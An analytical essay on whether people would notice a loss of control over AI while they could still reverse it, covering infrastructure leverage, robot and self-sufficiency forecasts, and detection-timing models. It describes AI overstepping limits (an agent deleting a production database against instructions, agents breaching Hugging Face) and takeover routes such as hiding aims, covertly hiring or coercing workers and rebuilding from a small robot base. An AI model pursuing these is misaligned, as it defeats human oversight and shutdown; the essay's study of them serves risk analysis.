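# Would humans recognize a loss of control over AI while they could still reverse it?

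## What does it mean to recognize a loss of control in time?

Every AI system in use today runs on machinery that people build, power and repair. If AI systems seized power against human wishes, a scenario called AI takeover, people could arguably reverse it by withdrawing this support while the systems still needed it. To do that in time, somebody has to notice a sign of the takeover, the right people have to agree on what it means, and they have to act before the systems can run without human support.

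### What an AI agent runs on

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, which let it work through a multi-step task without a person approving each step. The model is a very large file of numbers. It does nothing until someone loads it onto specialized chips in a data center, and those chips need electricity, cooling, network connections and eventually replacement.

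The research group AI Impacts traced how AI depends on people in an essay on whether an AI could survive killing everyone. People run the power plants and make spares for the many parts that break. The processors that run AI models last about five to seven years. Replacements come from a supply chain with only a few key firms at each step, scattered across the world, and engineers carry much of the know-how in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably cause its own end too, though more slowly.

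Infrastructure leverage is the power that this dependence gives people over AI systems. Control over electricity is its bluntest form. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the possibility of using the power supply to slow, interrupt or shut down large AI systems. It also cautions that energy is less concentrated than chips, and that data centers can turn to microgrids or to on-site generation that regulators watch less closely. The grid operator can't cut off power generated on site, but the plant's crew can still shut the plant down, and its fuel suppliers can stop deliveries.

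The lapse of leverage is the point after which withdrawing human support would no longer restore human control. It would come at the latest with self-sufficient AI, Ajeya Cotra's term for AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves if every human disappeared. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when that will happen. The lapse could come sooner if an AI won over or coerced enough of the people whose work it depends on. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard because there are so many of these people and they are so widely spread. A reader replied that the AI Impacts essay overstates the obstacles because it never considers how an AI would try to get around them.

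The essay also gives a good reason to expect that people would notice. An AI that meant to do without humans would first have to practice making chips and running a power grid on its own, and such practice is surely much easier to see than a hidden motive. But a company might also build a chip factory with hardly any staff to make money, and its owners would show it off to investors. People could therefore see the practice without recognizing it as a step toward losing control.

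### Losing control and being unable to regain it

Published definitions of loss of control differ on whether it includes cases where people can regain control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two definitions that came out of broad consultations. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, uses a narrower definition, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". In one real case, a coding agent deleted a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This case fits the European definition but not the report's, because regaining control was simple.

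Newer documents also differ on whether losing control means having no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that condition. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, omits it and defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use a still lower threshold, which is met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behavior.

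Loss of control here means a state in which people can no longer direct, constrain or stop an AI system whose actions matter. Whether they can regain control depends on how much leverage they still have. The definition includes reversible losses because, if it covered only irreversible ones, nobody could ever recognize a loss of control in time.

Three situations then need separate names: a contained incident, a failed intervention and an irreversible loss. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about military systems, describes a hypothetical operator who discovers that a logistics AI has been working from unreliable data and suspends its authority to redirect shipments. If the redirections stop, this is a contained incident. In the hypothetical, they continue. The main screen shows that the order was received, while another software agent with delegated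 authority keeps issuing changes through a separate service. This is a failed intervention. The operator has lost control over the operation but doesn't know it because of the confirmation message. Somebody could presumably still cut the power to the servers. The loss becomes irreversible when no such step would work.

Containing one incident is weak evidence that people could contain the next. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. People halted the breach, but the UN panel found that this gave no assurance that they could contain more capable agents.

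Stix and colleagues, who work at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, grade cases differently, by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). "Deviation" is easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction. They looked through 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control, and judged 12 concrete enough to estimate their economic impact. But they used the same economic estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart has no place for a loss that does little visible damage and lasts forever, which is the kind people seem most likely to miss. They also exclude human disempowerment because they consider it too uncertain for their method.

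### Three delays and a deadline

Onset is the moment when an AI begins to escape or displace human control, or when a gradual shift away from it begins. Two periods start at onset. One is the time people take to restore control, which has three stages, and the other is the time they have to do so.

| Quantity | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay (D) | at onset | when someone notices a relevant sign |
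| Recognition delay (A) | at the first noticed sign | when people with authority agree that control is being lost |
| Response delay (R) | at that agreement | when a measure that restores control takes effect |
| Leverage time (L) | at onset | at the lapse of leverage |

People recover control only if

**D + A + R < L**

Others have divided the process into similar stages. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, divides the problem into detection, escalation and containment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and lists ways each part can fail. Of its examples, lagging indicators lengthen D, decision paralysis lengthens A, and acting at the wrong moment undermines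 R. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a failure that speed cannot fix, in which the controller has correct information and gives the correct command, and the command arrives, but the process does not respond as expected. Trying to shut down an AI after leverage has lapsed would be a failure of this kind.

R lasts until the measure takes effect, which can be well after someone orders it. R was still growing when the logistics operator had a confirmation on the screen. The Eurasia Review piece therefore counts four steps against the available time: detecting the problem, deciding what to do, delivering the intervention and confirming its effect.

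The other side of the inequality is harder to observe. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo argues that the date to worry about is the point of no return, which may come years before any AI is visibly in charge. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still in its box. Nobody knows how to align it (make it pursue the goals people intend), rival developers are about to build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. Everyone in the example can still reach a power switch. In the terms of the table, leverage has not lapsed, but R now exceeds the leverage time left, because the response needs the agreement of people who will not give it in time. The outcome is therefore decided at Kokotajlo's point of no return, which can come before leverage lapses.

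D may have no end. Uuk and colleagues warn that the most severe incidents after a system's release may not be detectable, attributable or recoverable. If nobody ever notices a sign, the condition fails no matter how long the leverage lasts.

One way to take less time than the sum is to start responding before anyone has agreed on what is happening, so that R overlaps with A. The Eurasia Review piece proposes a similar approach for military AI, in which the operator responds to missing or unreliable evidence of control by reducing the system's permissions in proportion and moving to a safer mode, without waiting for proof of danger. This would often interrupt systems that were working properly, which is presumably why organizations would rather wait.

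### Noticing a sign without recognizing it

In an invented example, some of a company's AI agents begin running copies of themselves on day 0, on servers that nobody assigned to them. Researchers call a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission a rogue deployment. On day 9 a night-shift operator sees odd network traffic leaving the data center and reports it. The operator's manager looks at it, calls it a bug in the backup software and closes the ticket. Over the next weeks two more people see the traffic, find the closed ticket and go back to work. Then an engineer on an unrelated job works out what the traffic contains. The board meets on day 44 and agrees that the company has lost control of the agents. Tracing the copies and shutting them down takes until day 58.

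D was 9 days, A was 35 and R was 14, for a total of 58. If the leverage time was 90 days, the company got its systems back with about a month to spare. If it was 50 days, the company failed, because the board reached the right conclusion on day 44 and the shutdown took another 14 days. Had the manager and the board understood the traffic on the night of the first report, the shutdown would have been finished by day 23.

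The traffic looked much the same on day 44 as on day 9, but the explanation for it had changed. The first explanation, a bug, was reasonable. Odd traffic is nearly always a bug, and a manager who alerted the board every time would soon lose the job. The manager also had little to check the guess against. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of a loss of control, and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Closing the ticket made things worse, because everyone who saw the traffic afterwards already had an explanation for it.

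If the night-shift operator had guessed the truth on day 9, it would not have helped much, because the recognition delay ends only when people with the authority to act agree that control has been lost.

### Sudden and gradual onset

The invented company had a day 0, even if nobody knew it at the time. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public sources, notes that the founding literature on AI safety likewise mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a sufficiently capable system either has or has not crossed. It also describes a later view, in which humans lose control gradually through drift and dependency, and no discrete event need ever occur. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers gradual emergence more likely.

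When onset is sudden, the main danger is a covert takeover, in which an AI seizes control and hides its aims and actions until people can no longer reverse the takeover. Hiding affects D directly, and it also affects A, because an AI that cannot suppress a sign may still be able to offer an innocent explanation for it. L has a definite length, though nobody can measure it directly, and being in time means completing every step before a particular day.

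Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human influence through many separate decisions to rely on AI, without any single seizure of power. In Uuk and colleagues' account of this "passive" loss of control, competitive pressure and trust in the systems lead people to delegate important decisions, and those decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Very little of this needs to be hidden, and a bank that hands its lending decisions to an AI may well announce it publicly. D can therefore be close to zero while A runs for years, because the hard part is agreeing that a long series of sensible decisions adds up to a loss of control.

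A gradual loss of control has no natural onset date either. Kokotajlo allows that one may have begun years ago and still be under way. The condition still works if we measure both periods from today instead of from onset. It then compares the time people still need with how long their remaining leverage will last.

The form of that leverage also changes. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes escalating countermeasures against an AI that intends to undermine human control, and something like a circuit breaker for accidental loss of control. Its accidental cases include a society that has relied on AI for so long that it has lost survival skills or can no longer decide collectively to switch the systems off. The circuit breaker in such a society may still work. A hospital that has forgotten how to schedule operations without AI can still turn the system off, but doing so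 would harm patients. So in the gradual case, "in time" means while people would still accept the harm from turning back, and their willingness could end long before the power plants stop needing staff.

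## How long would AI systems go on needing people?

AI systems would stop much sooner without some kinds of human work than without others. A power plant that burns coal or gas soon stops if nobody brings fuel, while a data center can run for years without new chips. How long people keep leverage over AI systems therefore depends on which of these jobs machines take over first, and on whether the people in the remaining jobs would stop work if asked.

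### What would stop first

A common way to measure AI's dependence on people is to imagine everyone vanishing overnight. Randall Munroe, who created the webcomic xkcd, worked out what would happen to the power supply. Laughing Squid's *When Would the Last Light Source Would Go Out* describes his account, in which the big grids go down fairly soon and sources that don't depend on them last longer. The table lists his estimates for each kind of power plant, taken from a summary by Summiz, alongside the chip lifetime from AI Impacts. The entries for cooling and server repairs are rougher because they vary from building to building.

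| What AI needs | What people do for it | How long it might last without them |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Keep pumps and chillers working | Minutes after a breakdown, when the chips switch themselves off |
| Coal, oil and gas power | Deliver fuel | Hours |
| Nuclear power | Restart a reactor that has shut itself down | Until something goes wrong, most likely the failure of the grid |
| Diesel generators | Refill the tanks | Days to months |
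| Server repairs | Replace failed parts | Months of gradual decline |
| Geothermal and wind power | Service the machinery | A few years |
| Working AI chips | Replace worn-out ones | 5 to 7 years |
| New chips, and the mines behind them | Nearly everything | No effect until the existing chips wear out |

The jobs near the top give people leverage over AI that takes effect the same day. Those at the bottom give very little in an emergency; for example, existing AI systems could keep running into the 2030s even if every chip factory closed tomorrow.

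Data centers can't easily leave the grid. 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build* reports that getting an AI data center running takes a year, while building new energy infrastructure for it could take a decade. Disconnecting can also disrupt power for other customers. When one data center disconnected from PJM, a grid with 67 million customers, the power flickered in homes from Washington to Chicago.

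People disagree about whether an AI could survive the collapse of the grid. Some expect the power to fail within days or weeks, and the AI to fail with it. Others answer that an AI wouldn't need the whole grid. Hydroelectric plants can run unattended for weeks or months, solar panels last for decades, and an AI that expected the collapse could cut off most other customers and keep the electricity for itself.

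Both sides may be right, because they have different amounts of AI in mind. A house roof covered in solar panels produces roughly a kilowatt averaged over day and night, about what one top-end AI chip uses. Scattered panels and dams could keep a few copies of an AI running for a long time, but not the millions of copies that run today.

The thought experiment also leaves out the people who would still be alive in a real struggle for control and could disconnect a solar farm. A long-lasting power source protects an AI only if people can't reach it or are no longer able to try.

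The 2025 RAND study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examined whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team concluded an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people and hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support.

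An AI trying to kill everyone would find it hard to keep operating without people because the killing would take so long. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to find those survivors after the society that ran its power plants had collapsed. By then, according to the study quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". To kill the survivors, the AI would need its own electricity, working hardware and robots that could act for it in the physical world.

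The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that taking control requires far less than this. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The survivors could still run the power stations. The reply is right about control. RAND's fourth requirement applies to an AI whose goal is human extinction, but an AI whose goal is only to rule could keep people alive to maintain it.

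### Ten years or fifty

Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra defines it, would no longer need human maintainers. Even to keep running, such systems would need many robots to repair power stations, chips and buildings. To grow, they could at first make their software more efficient and fit more copies onto the same chips. Later they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations. They would also have to survive surprises such as geomagnetic storms.

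Cotra's definition covers both what machines are set up to do and what they could do in principle. If people still run a power plant that an AI could run with robots, the AI may have no robots there when it needs them. She considers this a strength of the definition because she expects companies to hand such work to AI almost as soon as AI can do it.

In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In a debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

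Lee argues from experience with machines that work outdoors. About six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that move at four miles an hour, delivered lunch. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee isn't sure exactly why, but he suspects repair work and thin profits. Self-driving cars took a similar path. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases, but nobody could predict how long the remaining errors would take to fix.

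Cotra's forecast relies on AI research speeding up before the robots arrive. In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she defines three stages in the automation of any industry. "Adequacy" comes when machines can first make any progress without people. "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would slow the industry more than removing the people would. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed the industry up.

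She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would need far less data to learn new skills such as mining or chipmaking. Automating the production of AI would then mainly require building enough robots and putting AI in enough places.

Cotra and Lee disagree largely about whether better AI would speed up slow physical work. Starship is only moderate evidence that it wouldn't, because thin profits can hold back a lunch delivery service for years but would do little to hold back robots that chipmakers and power companies badly wanted. Waymo is stronger evidence for Lee's view, since it had plenty of money and a valuable product but still took years to become reliable.

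### Robot bodies in late 2026

Lee's most concrete objection is that the human hand is hard to replicate. It has a great many touch sensors and can move in many ways, and picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force. Dancing is easier for robots. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware.

Tesla's experience in 2026 supports both. In October the company started making its Optimus humanoid on a production line in California, and ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) reported a target of 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. The same day, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, attributed the delay in customer deliveries to problems with hands, durability and AI. Rivals such as XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same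 problems. According to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*, the hands remain the toughest part of the design, and Tesla plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practice tasks because it has no large fleet to learn from.

Robot hands are improving, though. AgiLink, a spin-off of the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, has made more than 15,000, and City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share* describes a new model that senses touch over its whole surface. This touch sensing bears on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument, raised in the debate, that robots lack the sensors to collect the data they would need to learn human dexterity.

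Many jobs may not need dexterous hands. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) point out that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity, and that robots with simple grippers have done precise work when controlled by good software. Lee himself accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, though machines might first need bigger knobs. Reliability is therefore a more serious obstacle than dexterity.

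A human body can work for decades in all sorts of places. Lee contrasts it with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* reports Musk's remark that it would make no sense to sell a robot that breaks after a few weeks. The best evidence on the other side is a humanoid from Figure AI that worked for eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and took part in more than 30,000 vehicle production cycles, according to La Opinión's *Del prototipo a la fábrica*. But it worked alongside human teams, so its record doesn't show that it could have managed without them.

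An AI trying to survive could tolerate worse robots than a business could. Suppose a robot works for five days, breaks down, and then takes up one day of another robot's time. That leaves four days of useful work for every five, which would be good enough if there were nobody to hire, even though a factory owner who could hire a person would do better to do so. Lee concedes something close to this, saying that if only a thousand bodies were needed, an AI could get by with robots that broke down every week. But the repair time has to include making the spare parts and the work in the factories and mines that supply them, so one day may be very optimistic.

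Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee agrees that the number is very large. Robot makers are far from producing that many humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that they produced about 16,000 in 2025, with output doubling every six months.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ by about a factor of two. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) reports an industry body's figure of more than 40,000 from China alone, without explaining how it was counted. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives just over 22,000 for the whole world. Market share data fits the lower figure better. *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (Global Times) reports that AgiBot shipped 9,700 units for a 43.1%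 share, which implies a world total of about 22,500. Even the lower figure is high enough to keep output doubling about every six months.

But most of these robots couldn't help run a power plant. Denain and Rivière found that buyers mostly wanted humanoids for research or marketing. In the autumn of 2026 the Chinese company PrimeBOT went from 5,000 robots produced in total to 10,000 in two weeks, and Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* describes machines for homes, shops and schools that start at about $3,000. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. That number has risen rapidly, but the robots' repair costs, which he also wanted to watch, are much harder to find out.

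If a useful robot appeared, factories could increase production faster than Lee's examples suggest. Denain and Rivière imagine a leap in robots' ability that creates enormous demand at the end of 2027. New factories would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb, would limit production at first, since current supply is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million looks plausible.

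At 5 to 10 million a year, 20 million robots would take two to four years to build, and 100 million would take ten to twenty. Lee estimates that going from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years, which is reasonable if output stops growing but too slow if output keeps growing. The estimates assume ordinary human managers and workers and leave out robots that build other robots, which would speed up production later.

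The date when capable robots arrive matters more than how fast they can be produced. Tesla hopes to make its first robot deliveries to customers in late 2027, and a robot that can do most manual work by then would be a surprise. Cotra's five-year possibility therefore looks very hard to reach without some other route. Her ten-year forecast leaves time for such a robot to arrive around 2030 and be mass-produced for several years, and the 2026 evidence doesn't rule that out.

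### Know-how and the last one percent

Having enough good robots wouldn't by itself give AI systems the knowledge to run a chip factory. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work it out from textbooks and trial and error, though badly at first.

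Her first answer depends on people still being there to teach. An AI that has watched engineers for years would start from a much better position than Lee's stranded humans, so the know-how becomes less of a safeguard with every year that AI works in the factories. The second answer takes time, since a failed production run can waste weeks however clever the AI is.

Cotra expects regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks to delay automation of the whole chain by no more than a couple of years once AI can do the work, because chips are scarce and AI companies can buy or build the missing parts of the chain themselves. Tesla is already doing some of this. It makes the Optimus robot, is expanding its computing power and battery production, and is building a fabrication plant in Austin, where it plans to commission equipment in 2027.

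Lee doubts that the gains are so large inside a chip factory, where machines already do most of the routine work and people step in when one breaks. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, raised a harder problem for Cotra, the upstream suppliers. A company has an obvious reason to automate making AI chips, but much less reason to automate making a minor component five steps earlier in the supply chain. Lee says that if a mine in Chile supplies a necessary material, somebody has to be there to do what the machines can't.

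Existing factory automation fits Lee's view. Denain and Rivière count about 570,000 robotic arms built in 2025, and at the recent growth rate, output doubles about every eight years. An arm bolted to the floor is cheaper and tougher than a humanoid, and a person can carry the parts to it. Lee expects this arrangement to spread until machines do 95 to 99% of many jobs and people do the rest. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually do the remaining work too, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

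The last one percent of the work of supporting AI could keep it dependent on people for a long time, but far fewer people would have leverage over it. If 30 million people support AI today and automation removes 99% of their work, 300,000 people could do what remains.

Cotra can imagine a route around most of these obstacles, in which superintelligent systems direct people and robots in laboratory research until they develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves from common materials. The existence of bacteria shows that such machines are possible, but not how quickly an AI could design new ones. Lee suspects that it would take a different kind of technology and decades of development. Cotra won't put a very low probability on this route. If AI systems did take it, the number of robots could look reassuringly low until shortly before AI systems stopped needing people.

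### Losing the leverage early

People could lose their leverage over AI systems before those systems become self-sufficient. Suppose the systems need N people, and W people would keep working for them whatever everyone else decided. People have leverage while W is smaller than N. At self-sufficiency, N is zero, so nobody's refusal matters. But people also lose their leverage once W reaches N, provided the willing workers are in the right places and can do the right jobs.

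An AI could raise W with money. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that it might hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use the money to hire people. Most of them wouldn't need to support the AI's goals. A technician who repairs turbines for a wage rarely asks who ultimately owns the power plant, and an AI that acted through ordinary companies would give the technician no reason to ask. Deception would work on people who would refuse if they knew they were working for an AI, and coercion would work on some of those who did know.

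AI Impacts objects that an AI would need cooperation from too many people in too many places. This is a good objection while AI systems need tens of millions of people, but it weakens as automation reduces that number. Cotra says that once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors becomes very important in thinking about a takeover. She also raises the possibility of unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Experts in particular would then lose their leverage, because almost anybody could replace them.

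Lee thinks such a society would be technically possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at reasonable cost. He still expects it to need tens of millions of people, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Robot forecasts can't show whether they would, but the Dutch example suggests they might.

N can also be smaller than it looks, because an AI doesn't need to replace every job at once. It might only need to keep running until it could rebuild. Chip factories are the clearest example of something it could do without for a while. If, over six years, half of its chips failed and it made its software twice as efficient, it could run as many copies at the end as at the beginning without any new chips. Spare chips in warehouses would let it last longer. At the start, it would need only a secure source of power, a data center, and enough robots to repair both and begin making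 more robots.

Without the practice that AI Impacts describes, such an AI would be risking its survival on untested skills, so it would have good reason to wait unless it expected people to shut it down or replace it in the meantime. People could also easily attack a small group of robots that needed years or decades to rebuild an industry, and RAND's work suggests that even an extraordinary catastrophe would leave hundreds of thousands of survivors who might try. So this route probably requires either a disaster that has already left people unable to organize or sites that they can't find or reach.

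People could also lose their leverage without an AI doing anything, if they came to depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Farming is Cotra's example of an industry that is nowhere near running itself. Tractors and harvesters would produce nothing without people, yet if farmers gave them up and worked like medieval peasants, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. People can switch off every tractor, but doing so would cause a famine. An AI in hospitals, banking or the power grid could become just as hard to switch off while it still needed people for every repair.

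However, people could switch off only the AI system they distrusted and use an older model or a competitor's instead. This works as long as there is enough spare computing power to run the substitute and the substitute isn't compromised too. The dangerous case is a whole economy that relies on a few closely related models. Its leaders could still shut them down, but they would know that doing so would cause a disaster, and that their evidence against the models might be wrong.

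Dependence seems the most likely of the three to come first, because companies and governments are building it deliberately and each step brings a benefit. Hiring people comes later, when automation has reduced the number of people an AI would need. A plan to rebuild from a small base needs capable robots, so it would probably come last, shortly before self-sufficiency.

Each of these dates would be hard to recognize when it came. Even for self-sufficiency, Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots are common, AIs do most of the research, and people still do some tasks. Nobody would be sure whether those last workers were irreplaceable. The only direct test would be to send them all home and see whether anything stopped. No company would do that, because output would collapse if machines had only just become able to keep running without people.

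She would like someone to map the whole chain that produces and runs AI, record what people and machines each do, and track how many people it still needs. She guesses that the count would start in the tens of millions. A falling count would at least show that AI was becoming less dependent on people, but it wouldn't show how many of the people still needed had quietly become willing to work for an AI.

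## How can the speed of detection be compared with the loss of leverage?

Nobody knows when people will lose their leverage over AI, or how long they would take to recognize that they were losing control. But we can calculate how likely they would be to act in time under different guesses, and see which guesses affect the result most. People who guard nuclear sites already make a simpler version of this comparison.

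### Detection too late to count

The Twentieth International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a text on protecting nuclear sites, teaches "timely detection". A sensor helps only if, when it goes off, the thief still needs more time to reach the nuclear material than the guards need to arrive. The course calls the last sensor on the thief's route that meets this condition the critical detection point.

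Suppose guards need five minutes to reach a thief. A fence sensor detects half of all thieves, with nine minutes of their work remaining. A door sensor detects 60%, with six minutes remaining, and a vault sensor detects 99%, with two minutes remaining. The chance that a thief gets past both the fence and the door undetected is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, so the guards arrive in time in 80% of cases. The vault sensor has the highest detection rate but doesn't raise that figure, because two minutes is too short for the guards to arrive.

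People can reverse a loss of control only if D + A + R < L, where D is the time they take to detect it, A is the time they take to agree, R is the time they take to respond, and L is how long their leverage lasts, counted from onset. If leverage would last eight years, and people would need three years to agree and respond, a sign is useful only if somebody notices it in the first five years. The most convincing signs, such as a chip factory that runs without any staff, may well appear later than that.

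The course also calculates the chance of stopping a thief by multiplying the chance that the guards arrive in time by the chance that they then defeat the thief. It rates a site by its most vulnerable path, since the thief may choose that one. An AI planning a takeover could also choose the most vulnerable path, so good monitoring of data centers would help little if nobody were watching the companies that the AI could hire.

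Nuclear guards can measure how long it takes to drill through a vault door, but nobody can measure in advance how long humans have before they lose their leverage over AI. Comparing that time with how long they would take to recognize a loss of control therefore requires probabilities.

### A model with two rates

The simplest model assumes that recognition, if it hasn't happened yet, is equally likely to happen on any given day. It assumes the same about the lapse of leverage. Let λ be the yearly rate of recognition, which covers detection and agreement together, and let μ be the yearly rate at which leverage lapses. An event with an average wait of two years has a rate of 1/2. The chance that recognition comes first is its share of the combined rate:

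**P(recognition first) = λ / (λ + μ)**

People then need time to respond. If the response takes r years, leverage has to last another r years after recognition, and the chance of that is e^(−μr), where e is about 2.718. So the chance of regaining control is:

**P(in time) = λ / (λ + μ) × e^(−μr)**

Suppose, for illustration, that recognition takes two years on average, leverage lasts eight years on average and the response takes one year. Then λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.125, so the probability that recognition comes before leverage is lost is 0.5 / 0.625, or 0.80. The probability that leverage then lasts through the response is e^(−0.125), or about 0.88. Multiplying the two gives a probability of about 0.71 that the response is completed in time. If leverage lasts only two years on average, that probability falls to 0.50 × 0.61, or about 0.30.

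The first result may seem low, since people need an average of three years to recognize the loss of control and have an average of eight before they lose the leverage to reverse it. They still fail 29% of the time because recognition sometimes comes unusually late and leverage is sometimes lost unusually early.

None of these inputs is an estimate. Forecasts of when AI could operate without people differ by decades. Investigators have measured how long hidden computer intrusions go undetected, but those delays are only a rough guide to how long people would take to recognize a takeover.

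The constant rate is also unrealistic for leverage. It makes a lapse as likely tomorrow as on a day ten years from now, although AI systems that still need tens of millions of workers can't replace them overnight. At the other extreme, leverage might lapse on a fixed date, whether or not anyone knows the date. People then succeed if they recognize the problem at least a year before it. The table compares the two assumptions, keeping the two-year average for recognition and the one-year response.

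| Average time until leverage lapses | Chance of success if it could lapse at any time | Chance of success if the date is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 30% | 39% |
| 4 years | 52% | 78% |
| 8 years | 71% | 97% |
| 20 years | 86% | Over 99% |

The truth probably lies between the two columns. If leverage lasts only a couple of years, people will probably not recognize the loss of control in time under either assumption. If it lasts eight, whether they do depends heavily on how likely an early lapse is, which an average can't show.

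The formula also shows that shortening the response raises the chance of success more than cutting the average time to recognition by the same amount. In the case with a 30% chance of success, a response six months faster raises the chance to 39%, while cutting six months from the average recognition time raises it to only 35%. A faster response helps in every case where people recognize the problem, whereas faster recognition saves the most time in the slowest cases, when it is usually too late anyway.

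The model also assumes that recognition always comes eventually, but Uuk and colleagues warn that people may never detect the worst incidents. If a quarter of takeovers gave no sign that anyone could recognize, the chance of 71% would fall to 53%, and faster responses could not help in those cases.

### How fast an alarm can be

Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that covers the first part of the delay, D. It is the study of how soon someone following a stream of measurements can tell that something has changed, without raising false alarms too often.

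*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the subject to factories, where Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside set limits. Because each alarm depends on only one measurement, a small but lasting change can go unnoticed for a long time. In 1954, E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum".

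Suppose a company measures the network traffic leaving its data center every day. CUSUM gives each measurement a score, which is positive if the measurement is more likely after a change than before it, and negative if it is less likely. The company adds each day's score to a running total, which resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Before a change, the scores are negative on average, so the total stays low. After a change, they are positive on average, so the total climbs until it reaches a threshold and sets off an alarm.

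Each score is a logarithm. If a day's traffic is 1.5 times more likely when an AI is copying itself out than on a normal day, the score is ln 1.5, or about 0.4. Using logarithms lets us add scores instead of multiplying probabilities. The average daily score after the change, written I here, measures how much information each observation carries.

Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, show how well this can work. They generated random numbers and, after the first 500, raised the average by a tenth of a standard deviation (the typical size of the random variation). The change was too small to see on a graph, but CUSUM detected it 60 observations later. A lower threshold would have detected it sooner, but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

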